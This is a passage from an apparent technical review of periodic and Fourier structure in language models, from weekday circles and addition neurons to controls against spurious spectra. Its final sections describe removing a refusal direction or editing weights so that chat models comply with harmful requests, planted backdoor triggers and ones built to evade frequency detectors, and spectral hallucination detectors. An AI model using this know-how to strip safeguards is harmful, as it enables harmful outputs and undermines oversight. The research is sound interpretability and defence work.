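Weekdays and months repeat in a cycle, so circular representations are less surprising for them than for numbers. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these circles without specifying them in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features from a model's activations, and grouped features with similar directions. In some of the groups from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the seven days or the twelve months lay on a circle in calendar order.

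They then asked the models questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day's point on the circle to another day's position and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector. The circle contains enough information for later layers to identify the starting day, but the experiment doesn't show how they use it.

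Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because the representation of "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday. In October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved the vector for a weekday around the circle in equal steps and found that the output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days.

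In their main experiments, on Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that position on the weekday circle tracks the time of day. Clock times shifted the vectors around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector along the circle barely affected the model's predicted hour for a train's departure, whereas moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Weekdays in natural text also clustered at seven positions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

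A Fourier transform over the weekdays could not have revealed this, because its spectrum depends only on the values at the seven days, not on what lies between them.

### Calendar questions answered by ordinary addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer calendar questions. To work out six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14, as it would for plain numbers, and then converts 14 to February. Small networks trained on modular addition suggest a different method, in which the model would rotate a circle of months by the right number of steps.

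To locate the calculation, they searched for small sets of directions along which swapping a vector's contents between two questions changed the answer as expected. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month or the number of months to add succeeded more than 95% of the time. After the MLP, success for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the result worked almost perfectly. Weekdays, hours and plain addition followed much the same pattern. At the position where the model gives its answer, they could reliably detect circles for the resulting day or month only in layers 22 to 25, after the inputs had been combined.

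Transfers between tasks give the clearest evidence. Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into calendar questions, and the model converted the sum to the matching month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. For months, this was about as accurate as usual. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. It also output different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, which both stand for March, so it had not yet taken the remainder after dividing by 12.

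This also explains many of the model's mistakes. When it answered a question about months incorrectly, such as which month comes twenty months after October, the transfer still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for waves in the intermediate sum. Probes trained only on plain addition found periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the shorter periods also formed circles in the calendar tasks. When the model is asked which month comes four months after March, the sum is 3 + 4 = 7. Changing the waves to those for 6 should make it answer June instead of July, and such changes usually moved the answer towards the target. But the researchers had to enlarge the waves tenfold, which suggests that the model also relies on other information.

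In layer 18, 28 neurons (0.2% of the layer's MLP) do most of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers. Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum and writes to the waves with the same period.

The design of these neurons may help explain the multiplication that earlier studies could not. In Llama, each MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by the other, so it can form a product directly, which a ReLU neuron cannot. In calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one factor from the starting point and the other from the amount to add. In one neuron with period 5, the first factor is active for starting hours such as 15:00, and the second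 is active when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5.

The neurons produce the answer together. When the model computes the time four hours after 18:00, each neuron with period 5 contributes an arrow on the circle for that period, and the sum of the arrows points to 22 modulo 5, which is 2. Neurons with other periods do the same on their own circles. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the opposite parity.

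This comes closest to a complete account of addition in a pretrained model, but it has gaps. For plain addition, all 28 neurons mix both inputs in both factors, and Feucht and colleagues do not derive a formula for the result. They also do not explain how later layers turn 14 into February. They studied one model and only questions that count forwards.

### Comparing the accounts

The headline figures for these accounts are hard to compare because each study measures success differently.

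| Account | Model | Main causal result | Unexplained step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high frequencies | GPT-2-XL, trained further on addition | Removing both types of component's high frequencies leaves 27% accuracy | How the layers combine the inputs |
| A circle for each digit | Llama 3 8B | 10–15% of edits give the exact number | How digits are added and carried |
| Helix | GPT-J | 86% of the real vector's effect in addition | How MLPs form the helix for a + b |
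| Narrow rules | Llama 3 8B | Circuit preserves 96% of performance on correct answers | How separate rules come to agree |
| Size and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing one path leaves the other in place | What the substitute model misses |
| Shared base-10 addition | Llama-3.1-8B | 28 neurons preserve 86% accuracy when the rest of their layer is off | How the sum becomes a date or time |

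All of these accounts describe numbers in ways tied to base 10, and most combine a rough size with exact information about digits or remainders. The helix and the digit circles describe how a model represents numbers, while the narrow rules describe individual neurons, and all of these descriptions can be true of the same model.

They differ more seriously over which components calculate the remainders. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to attention, while the studies of GPT-J and Llama attribute the decisive step to MLPs. They possibly disagree because attention often passes on results that earlier MLPs computed. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found five heads that do this, most of them in layers 24 to 26. Filtering attention's output would remove those results regardless of which component computed them. The models and training also differ, so the disagreement may be partly real.

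The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are evidence for a coordinated calculation rather than a loose collection of rules. They fall into groups by period, and the outputs within each group add up to the correct angle. But they are all in one layer, and the test left the other layers intact. The later neurons that turn the sum into an answer could still work as a loose collection of rules, as Nikankin and colleagues describe.

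Most of these experiments avoid carrying between tokens, because the whole answer fits in one token. In longer sums, carrying causes some errors. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication mistakes, describes Wen and colleagues' explanation that answers to ten-digit additions tend to be off by one because noise pushes a carry over a digit boundary. How a model splits numbers into tokens can also determine whether waves appear. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition from scratch, sums spread over several tokens led to circular representations, because each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000. With single-token sums, the outcome depended on the optimizer.

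## Periodic structure without a periodic computation

Number embeddings can have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even if the model has learned almost nothing about remainders. Fu and colleagues found these peaks in every system they examined that learns from ordinary text: transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models such as Mamba, and GloVe word vectors, an older method that uses only counts of how often words appear near each other. The same periods appear without any model in the Fourier transform of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

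### Spikes without readable remainders

To find out whether the peaks are of any use, Fu and colleagues trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read each number's remainder from its embedding. Their score, Cohen's κ, corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

where T is the modulus. It is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect probe. The table gives it as a percentage.

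| Source of the number vectors | Remainder modulo 2 | Remainder modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| LSTM | Chance | Chance |
| Raw token counts | Chance | Chance |

Gated DeltaNet is a recent recurrent design, and the LSTM is a much older one. The LSTM has more power at period 10 than the transformer, so ranking the two by their spikes would wrongly put the LSTM first. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw counts, which suggests that its embeddings hold little about a number beyond how common it is.

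Recurrence does not prevent a network from computing with periodic structure. The recurrent network that Rangamani trained on modular addition depended on its periodic components. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also repaired much of the damage.

Eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, scored at least 98 for the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, so the failure does not extend to the larger models that people use for arithmetic. Remainders modulo 7 are harder, and only DeepSeek-V3 scored well above chance on them, with 84.

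### What a spike measures

The numbers from 0 to N − 1 fall into T classes by their remainder when divided by T. Fu and colleagues proved that the embeddings' total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on) is proportional to the variance of the class averages. This power therefore measures how far apart the class averages lie, but not how widely the embeddings in each class scatter around their average.

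If the power is zero, all the class averages are equal, and no linear classifier can separate the classes cleanly. A linear probe can still do better than chance, so Fu and colleagues' claim that none can is slightly too strong. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the embeddings −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The even numbers and the odd numbers both average 0, so there is no power at period 2. Guessing "even" for negative values and "odd" for positive ones is still right for four of the six numbers.

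For the other half of the theorem, they construct embeddings with as much power as one likes but no usable remainders. Write n as r + mT, where r is the remainder, and let

e(n) = A·r + B·m

With T = 10, r is the last digit and m is the rest of the number, so 347 has r = 7 and m = 34. The power at period 10 depends only on A, while B spreads out each class. Here are three cases for the numbers 0 to 999, with A = 1:

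| B | Amplitude at period 10 | Amplitude at neighbouring frequencies | Accuracy of the best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1,618 | About 0.8 | 100% |
| 1 | 1,618 | About 160 | At most 10.9% |
| 10 | 1,618 | About 1,600 | At most 10.9% |

In the first case, each last digit has its own interval on the number line. When B is 1, the number 347 becomes 41, and so do 356, 365 and seven others, each with a different last digit, so no classifier can tell these ten numbers apart, even though the peak is ten times as high as the values beside it. When B is 10, e(n) equals n, and there is no peak.

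Fu and colleagues use values of B above 9A in their proof, so their example has a lot of power at period 10, but the spike barely rises above its surroundings, if at all. When B = 1, the spike is clearly visible but just as useless.

Something similar happens in the trained LSTM. Fu and colleagues looked for the direction that best separates the last digits and found that the ratio of variance between classes to variance within them was two orders of magnitude smaller than in the transformer. The usual spectrum doesn't show this because it sums power over all embedding dimensions, which discards information about direction.

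### Removing information from the training text

If token counts are enough to produce spikes, something else in the text must make the remainders readable. To find out what, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text.

| Training text | κ for the remainder modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can influence one another | 77.2 |
| Cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
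| No number can influence another | 45.0 |
| Cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Number sequences exchanged between documents | 28.8 |
| Every number drawn at random, with the original frequencies | Chance |

All these models had nearly the same spikes, but the remainders became less readable as the models lost information about which words and numbers appear together. No single kind of information accounted for the whole score.

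Readable remainders may help with arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained two of the models further on sums of six and nine digits, the model first trained on the unchanged text learned faster than the one first trained on the random numbers. But the second model had also missed everything else a model can learn about numbers from text, so the remainders may not be why the first learned faster.

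Models that learned addition from scratch developed readable remainders when the sums spanned several tokens but not when each sum was a single token. Those two tasks also differed in the length of the numbers, so Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. Models using the tokenizer that splits numbers into chunks of three digits developed spikes and readable remainders at 2, 5 and 10, while models using the one that turns most six-digit numbers into a single token developed neither.

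The numeral system determines the periods. Models that added in base 10 had perfect probes for periods 2, 5 and 10, and models that added in base 15 had them for 3, 5 and 15. Probes on base-16 models stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues point to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor and 16 does not. Three bases are too few to confirm this explanation, and another power of a prime, such as 9 or 25, would be an easy test.

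### The objection to earlier studies

Fu and colleagues write that earlier studies, including Nanda and colleagues' and Zhou and colleagues' study of GPT-2-XL, concluded from spectra that models had learned modular structure. This is unfair to Nanda and colleagues, who also ran ablations on the modulus-113 transformer and confirmed that its answers depend on its key frequencies. Token counts could not have produced the waves at those frequencies, because every number appears equally often in the addition table.

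Zhou and colleagues also removed frequencies, but in two broad bands. Their results therefore show that the model needs high frequencies, but not that it needs periods 2, 5 and 10 in particular.

### Waves from word statistics

Text can also give embeddings a wavy shape through the company words keep. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a measure of association between two words i and j, which is approximately

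log(P_ij / (P_i · P_j))

Here P_ij is how often the two words occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. Models such as word2vec learn word vectors from these co-occurrences alone, and the vectors encode the strongest eigenvectors of the table of associations. If the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, the table is circulant and its eigenvectors are Fourier waves. The months then form a circle, although word2vec has no later layers that could use the circle to calculate.

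Years don't wrap around, but the association between two years still depends mainly on the interval and fades roughly exponentially as the interval grows. The resulting embeddings are again sines and cosines, though they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. Apart from the scaling of the axis, a wave that oscillates at rate k has the amplitude

√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where σ determines how slowly the association fades. Slow waves are therefore the strongest. The first two principal components trace an open arc, and the faster, weaker waves add ripples to it. Karkada and colleagues found close matches to these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of a large language model.

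Karkada and colleagues deleted all associations between months from the table, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in order around a circle. (They left out May, which has other meanings.) Other words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

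A linear probe can succeed for the same reason. Karkada and colleagues proved that such a probe can decode a position, such as a year, from embeddings of this kind, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Decoding a quantity therefore doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Waves from principal component analysis

The analyst's own method can introduce waves as well. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus random noise, so nothing repeats. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, nevertheless proved that the principal components of a long walk in many dimensions are cosines. Over n steps, component k follows

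cos(πkt/n)

and holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is about 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. They took a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and plotted pairs of components against each other. The result was a set of smooth arcs and loops that an analyst could easily take for a discovery.

Nearby positions are similar and distant ones are not, as with years in text, and slow waves efficiently summarize any data with that property. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) demonstrates the effect for smooth signals and for brief signals shifted in time, both of which are common in recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording discuss Shinn's paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023).

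One way to handle the problem is to require independent evidence. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies principal component analysis to the functions that transformers compute at successive points in training. It treats a turn in the resulting curve as meaningful only because the loss on unfamiliar inputs follows the same trend.

The phantom waves that smoothness produces are slow, and the slowest is the strongest. They can't explain the key frequencies of the modulus-113 transformer, such as 14, 35 and 52, which are scattered over the whole range, or the periods 2, 5 and 10 in language models. But the helix account also includes a wave with period 100, fitted to the numbers 0 to 99. This wave completes only one cycle over those numbers, and smoothness alone could produce something close to it. Fitting the helix to the numbers in shuffled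 order doesn't rule this out, because shuffling destroys smoothness along with any real cycle.

### Counting characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that a model does use rippled representations in a task with no cycle. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a document, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit. Its input tokens come without character counts, so the model has to compute them.

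For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors after an early layer. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance in these averages, which lay along a twisting curve that resembles a helix when plotted in the first three components. The vectors for nearby counts are similar. As the gap between counts grows, the similarity becomes negative and then positive again, a pattern known as ringing.

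In signal processing, ringing appears when a sharp peak loses its high frequencies. Ideally, each count's representation would resemble only those of its closest neighbours, but that would take many more than six dimensions. For points on a circle, the table of ideal similarities is circulant, and the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the strongest Fourier waves and drops the others, which leaves ripples. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its neighbours and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a similar rippled curve. Both the analysis and the simulation used a circle to avoid end points, which the real character count has. The open arcs that Karkada and colleagues derived for calendar years suggest that this simplification does little harm.

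To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace containing it and, for comparison, random subspaces of the same size. Removing the curve's subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the vector for the true count with the one for a different count, the model changed where it predicted the line break.

Attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve onto the other. One head lines up each count with a slightly larger width, so it responds most strongly when the line is nearly full. Other heads use different offsets, and their combined output gives a fine-grained estimate of how many characters remain. The clock algorithm rotates points to add numbers, but this rotation compares two lengths, and neither length wraps around. An analyst who found the curve and the rotation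 could easily have concluded that the model was doing modular arithmetic.

A linear probe would also have been misleading, because it predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

### Controls for a Fourier claim

To argue that a network computes with waves, an analyst needs more than a spectrum. Four controls cover most of the errors described above.

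The analyst should first work out what spectrum to expect if the network had learned nothing of interest. For numbers in a language model, this is the spectrum of the raw token counts or, better, of a model trained on text with randomly drawn numbers. The LSTM would have failed this comparison. For principal components, a suitable baseline is a random walk with as many steps as there are inputs, rather than shuffled inputs, which are too easy to beat.

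Analysts can then use a probe to test whether the periodic part is readable, provided they score it on numbers left out of its training. The embeddings in the experiments by Fu and colleagues have 1,024 dimensions and there are only 1,000 numbers, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training numbers, even a meaningless one. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by always testing on a held-out tenth of the numbers. Comparing scores across moduli also helps, since a probe that did equally well for every modulus would provide little evidence about a particular spike.

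A network can contain a periodic pattern without using it, so the third control is an ablation. The analyst removes the claimed frequencies and compares the drop in performance with the drop from removing random ones. Sager and colleagues made this comparison in their networks for addition modulo 31, but the random frequencies were weaker on average, so removing them also changed the weights less. A stricter version would remove equal amounts of variance. It also helps to keep only the claimed frequencies and check that the network still works.

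Finally, the proposed mechanism should predict behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find it. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes. When they inserted it into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, the model stopped predicting the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction came mostly from code. The pizza formula passed a similar test when it correctly predicted which pairs of numbers a network with only one circle would get wrong. The idea that the weekday circle represents continuous time failed such a test when Gupta and colleagues moved a vector from one day to the next.

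## Applying frequency analysis to safety-relevant behaviour

Whether a language model refuses harmful requests or deceives its users matters more for AI safety than how it adds numbers, but neither behaviour has an obvious frequency. We can better judge whether Fourier analysis could still help explain these behaviours by looking at what its successes had in common.

### Conditions behind the successes

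The small networks that add, multiply or compose permutations gave analysts four advantages, which refusal and deception mostly lack.

| Advantage | Modular addition | Refusal | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list of inputs | 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs | About 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens | Whole conversations |
| Known order or group structure | Addition modulo 113 | None known | None known |
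| Known right answer | For every pair | Disputed in borderline cases | Depends on what the model takes to be true |
| Network with a single task | Yes | No | No |

Studies of pretrained language models got most of these advantages by restricting the prompts. For example, Llama-3.1-8B can do many other tasks, but Feucht and colleagues gave it only sums and calendar questions, which had ordered inputs and known answers.

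When every possible input can be listed, an analyst can apply the Fourier transform to the whole table of answers and check every pair. This is infeasible for refusal, because Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹ different ten-token prompts. An analyst can sample prompts instead, but a sample shows what usually happens, and failures of refusal are often unusual. For example, attackers sometimes append an adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking tokens that makes a model comply, and random sampling would practically never produce one. Compact proofs would make sampling unnecessary, but researchers have obtained useful ones only for small networks.

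A more basic obstacle is that requests have no natural order. In modular addition, adding 1 moves every number one place around a circle. A request for a poem, a tax question and a request for bomb-making instructions have no such arrangement, and no known operation combines two requests into a third. An analyst could sort requests by how harmful people judge them to be. But if the model's internal vectors changed gradually along that scale, their principal components would show slow waves just because the change was smooth, as happens with random walks.

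Right answers are also harder to establish. Anyone can check a sum modulo 113, but people disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Deception adds a further difficulty, because labelling statements "true" or "false" doesn't separate lies from mistakes. A lie requires the speaker to believe the statement is false. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it had added 36 and 59, the tracing did not show whether the model had any access to its real method.

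The transformer trained to add modulo 113 did nothing else, so keeping only its ten key directions did no harm. In a chat model, the layers that contribute to refusal also help it translate and write code, so an analyst has to check that an intervention leaves those abilities intact. Deception probably draws on several abilities, such as knowing the truth and predicting what a listener will believe.

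Three of these gaps would hamper any attempt at complete reverse engineering. The missing order is a problem for Fourier analysis in particular, so methods that don't need an order should get further, and they have done so for refusal.

### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used averages instead of the Fourier transform used in the studies of arithmetic. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its internal vectors at the tokens that follow the instruction in the chat format. At each layer and each of these positions, they subtracted the average vector for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on further instructions while changing little else.

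To remove a direction r of length 1 from a vector x, they replaced x with

x − (r · x) r

where r · x measures how far x extends along r. If r is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (2, 1), then r · x is 2 and the new vector is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r. They did this at every layer and token position, so that the model could not represent the direction anywhere.

In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made the models comply with harmful instructions they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

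Editing the weights can make the same removal permanent. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the model produced the harmful content. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation.

| Model | Unedited | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
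|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

The edit works on all four models when they have no system prompt, but the Llama-2 models still refuse most requests when given one. They must therefore be able to refuse without the direction. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but Arditi and colleagues found that its content alone does not explain the difference.

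The modulus-113 transformer provided similar evidence, since removing ten directions destroyed its ability to add. But Nanda and colleagues also had a formula for the value along each direction for any pair of inputs, such as a multiple of cos(w(a + b)). Nobody has a comparable formula for refusal, so an analyst has to run the model to measure a new request's value along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues identified a representation and showed that it affects behaviour, but left open how the earlier layers compute it.

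### More than one direction

Later work has corrected the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and comply with harmful ones when removed. They also penalized directions whose removal changed the model's answers to harmless requests.

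The resulting directions had fewer side effects. Removing the averaged direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7. Wollschläger and colleagues also found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few basic directions, where no weight is negative.

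Two orthogonal directions can still interact, because removing one in an early layer may change how strongly later layers produce the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that do not affect each other under intervention, and found several. The difference between two averages cannot show that there are several, because it is always a single vector.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline for different reasons, such as being harmful, being incomplete or asking for something the model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

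Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in about the same proportion, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it phrased the refusal. With the direction for safety refusals removed, the model seldom declined harmful requests, but it still declined roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete or unsupported ones. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues traced this pattern to a core of features that all kinds of refusal share, plus many specialized ones. An analyst who only added directions would have concluded that the mechanism was simpler than it is.

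*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness and refusal have different directions in a model's activations. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction can make the model classify a harmless instruction as harmful, while shifting them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing that classification. This suggests that the model computes whether a request is harmful before it computes how to respond.

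Researchers have also looked for the components that produce these directions. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* that intervening on 28% to 48% of the earlier components reproduces most of the effect. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that removing five attention heads weakened a direction common to both kinds of refusal more than removing random heads did, but cautions that this does not establish a complete causal circuit.

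Together, these tools have recovered a rough sequence of steps and some of the parts involved, without any periodic structure. The counterpart of the addition formula would be a rule for what counts as harmful, and they have not recovered one.

### Symmetries beyond arithmetic

A more optimistic view is that the main lesson is to look for a basis that matches a symmetry of the task, whether or not it consists of waves. This basis came from the logarithm for multiplication, from irreducible representations for permutations, and from the Hadamard functions for XOR. Language models may contain more such symmetries than researchers have noticed. For example, the circle of months arises without design from a regularity in how often words occur together.

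There is also a mathematical reason to look for waves outside modular tasks. Convolving the one-hot lists for a and b gives the one-hot list for a + b. The Fourier transform turns convolution into ordinary multiplication, frequency by frequency, and it is essentially the only change of basis that does this for every list. It is therefore a natural way for a network to compute a sum from two one-hot inputs.

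But this argument is too broad, because ordinary addition of one-hot numbers is also a convolution. Ordinary addition has no wraparound, so a network doesn't need a circle and can more easily convert each token into a magnitude and add the magnitudes. The evidence is mixed, which is consistent with this objection. GPT-2-XL formed no Fourier peaks when it learned addition from scratch, while pretrained models combine waves with a direction that represents a number's size.

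For refusal, the obvious symmetries are changes that should make no difference, such as rewording or translating a request. A Fourier basis matched to these symmetries would reveal less than one does for modular addition, which is informative because changing either input changes the answer. If the model refuses every version of a request in a group of rewordings, its answer is constant over the group, and the transform of a constant function has only a constant term. The spectrum would confirm that the wording doesn't matter, but it wouldn't show how the model distinguishes the request from a harmless one.

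Such a transform might be more useful when applied to a model's intermediate layers. Early layers must represent two wordings differently, so the model would stop distinguishing them at the layer where every term except the constant fades. None of the studies described here has tried this. SPEX, which masks words in a prompt, needs no symmetry among requests. It could identify words that together trigger a refusal, but not the mechanism behind the refusal.

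Nanda has said that people overrate his result on grokking. He thinks its main contribution was to show that researchers can reverse-engineer a non-trivial algorithm from a trained network. He considers the techniques specific to modular addition and not very useful on real models, although he hoped they might help explain how language models add, and they largely have. He also warned that people underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret, which fits the refusal research better. Refusal still has no description as detailed as the formulas for individual neurons that came from four years of work on modular addition.

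### Frequency patterns in backdoor triggers

An analyst can detect a problem without explaining it if good and bad cases differ reliably. Frequency analysis has had some success in detecting backdoors in image classifiers this way. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. It makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image.

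*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng et al., 2021) compared the frequency spectra of images with and without common backdoor triggers. Natural images have most of their strength at low spatial frequencies, while many triggers added a noticeable amount at high ones. A sharp-edged patch does this for the same reason that a list with a single nonzero entry has a spectrum that covers all frequencies. A detector trained on such spectra found 98.5% of the triggers without any knowledge of the attacked model.

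The same paper then constructed smooth triggers without the high-frequency traces, so those traces are a feature of particular attacks rather than of backdoors in general. Later attacks place the trigger directly in chosen frequencies, which spreads a faint change over the whole image. Defenders can train on the new triggers too, but they then have to respond each time attackers change them.

This method examines only the inputs, not the network. It also depends on pixels having positions, which give "high frequency" a clear meaning. A trigger phrase in a prompt has no equivalent of a sharp edge in an image. However, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that inspecting a model's weights cannot always reveal a backdoor either, even in models built from random Fourier features.

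### Spectral detectors of false answers

Most work that uses spectra to detect problems in language models concerns hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

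Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucination Detection*, applied a Fourier transform across a model's layers. In each layer, they recorded four vectors for the last token of the answer: the outputs of attention and of the MLP, and the running total after each. A 32-layer model gives a list of 128 values for each dimension. They transformed each list, kept the strongest non-constant component, and trained a classifier on the results to detect hallucinations.

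Li and colleagues' detector achieved AUROCs from 80.7 to 94.7 across two models and four question-answering datasets (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, SciQ and NQ Open). None of the ten other methods exceeded 81.3. But Li and colleagues trained their detector on labelled answers and did not compare it with an ordinary classifier trained on the same internal vectors, so much of the advantage could come from the labels.

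Results from another detector make this more plausible. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested attention-based methods on three models and six question-answering datasets, with and without labels. The table compares its results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with those of Li and colleagues.

| Detector | Trained on labels | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | NQ Open |
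|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention score, combined over heads | No | 53.2 | 54.1 | 55.6 |
| Self-attention scores, separate for each head | Yes | 84.2 | 81.4 | 79.3 |
| Graph eigenvalues of attention | Yes | 88.9 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| Fourier transform across layers | Yes | 86.7 | 81.5 | 80.7 |

The two groups labelled answers differently, so small differences between the last row and the others mean little. The increase from the first row to the second is large, however, and does not come from using a spectrum. Keeping the heads separate and training on labels is enough to come within three points of the Fourier method on all three datasets.

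Li and colleagues replaced the transform with a simpler summary, the largest value in each list, and the detector got worse. This shows that the transform retains more information than the maximum, but a single value retains very little. The four kinds of vector in their lists also recur in the same order in every layer, so if one kind tends to be larger than the others, the list has a pattern that repeats every four entries whatever the model is writing. A peak at that frequency would result from how the list was sampled. Its height might still help the detector, but it would not be evidence that the model's reasoning is periodic.

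#### What the graph eigenvalues measure

The method of Binkowski and colleagues is spectral in the other sense, since it uses eigenvalues. They treated the tokens as points in a graph and the attention between them as weighted connections. They computed the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, from each head's attention matrix A. The diagonal matrix D holds the average attention each token receives from itself and later tokens. They hoped the Laplacian's eigenvalues would reveal bottlenecks in the flow of information.

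Because a token can't attend to later tokens, every entry of L above the diagonal is 0, and the eigenvalues of such a matrix are simply its diagonal entries. Suppose three tokens divide their attention as follows:

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
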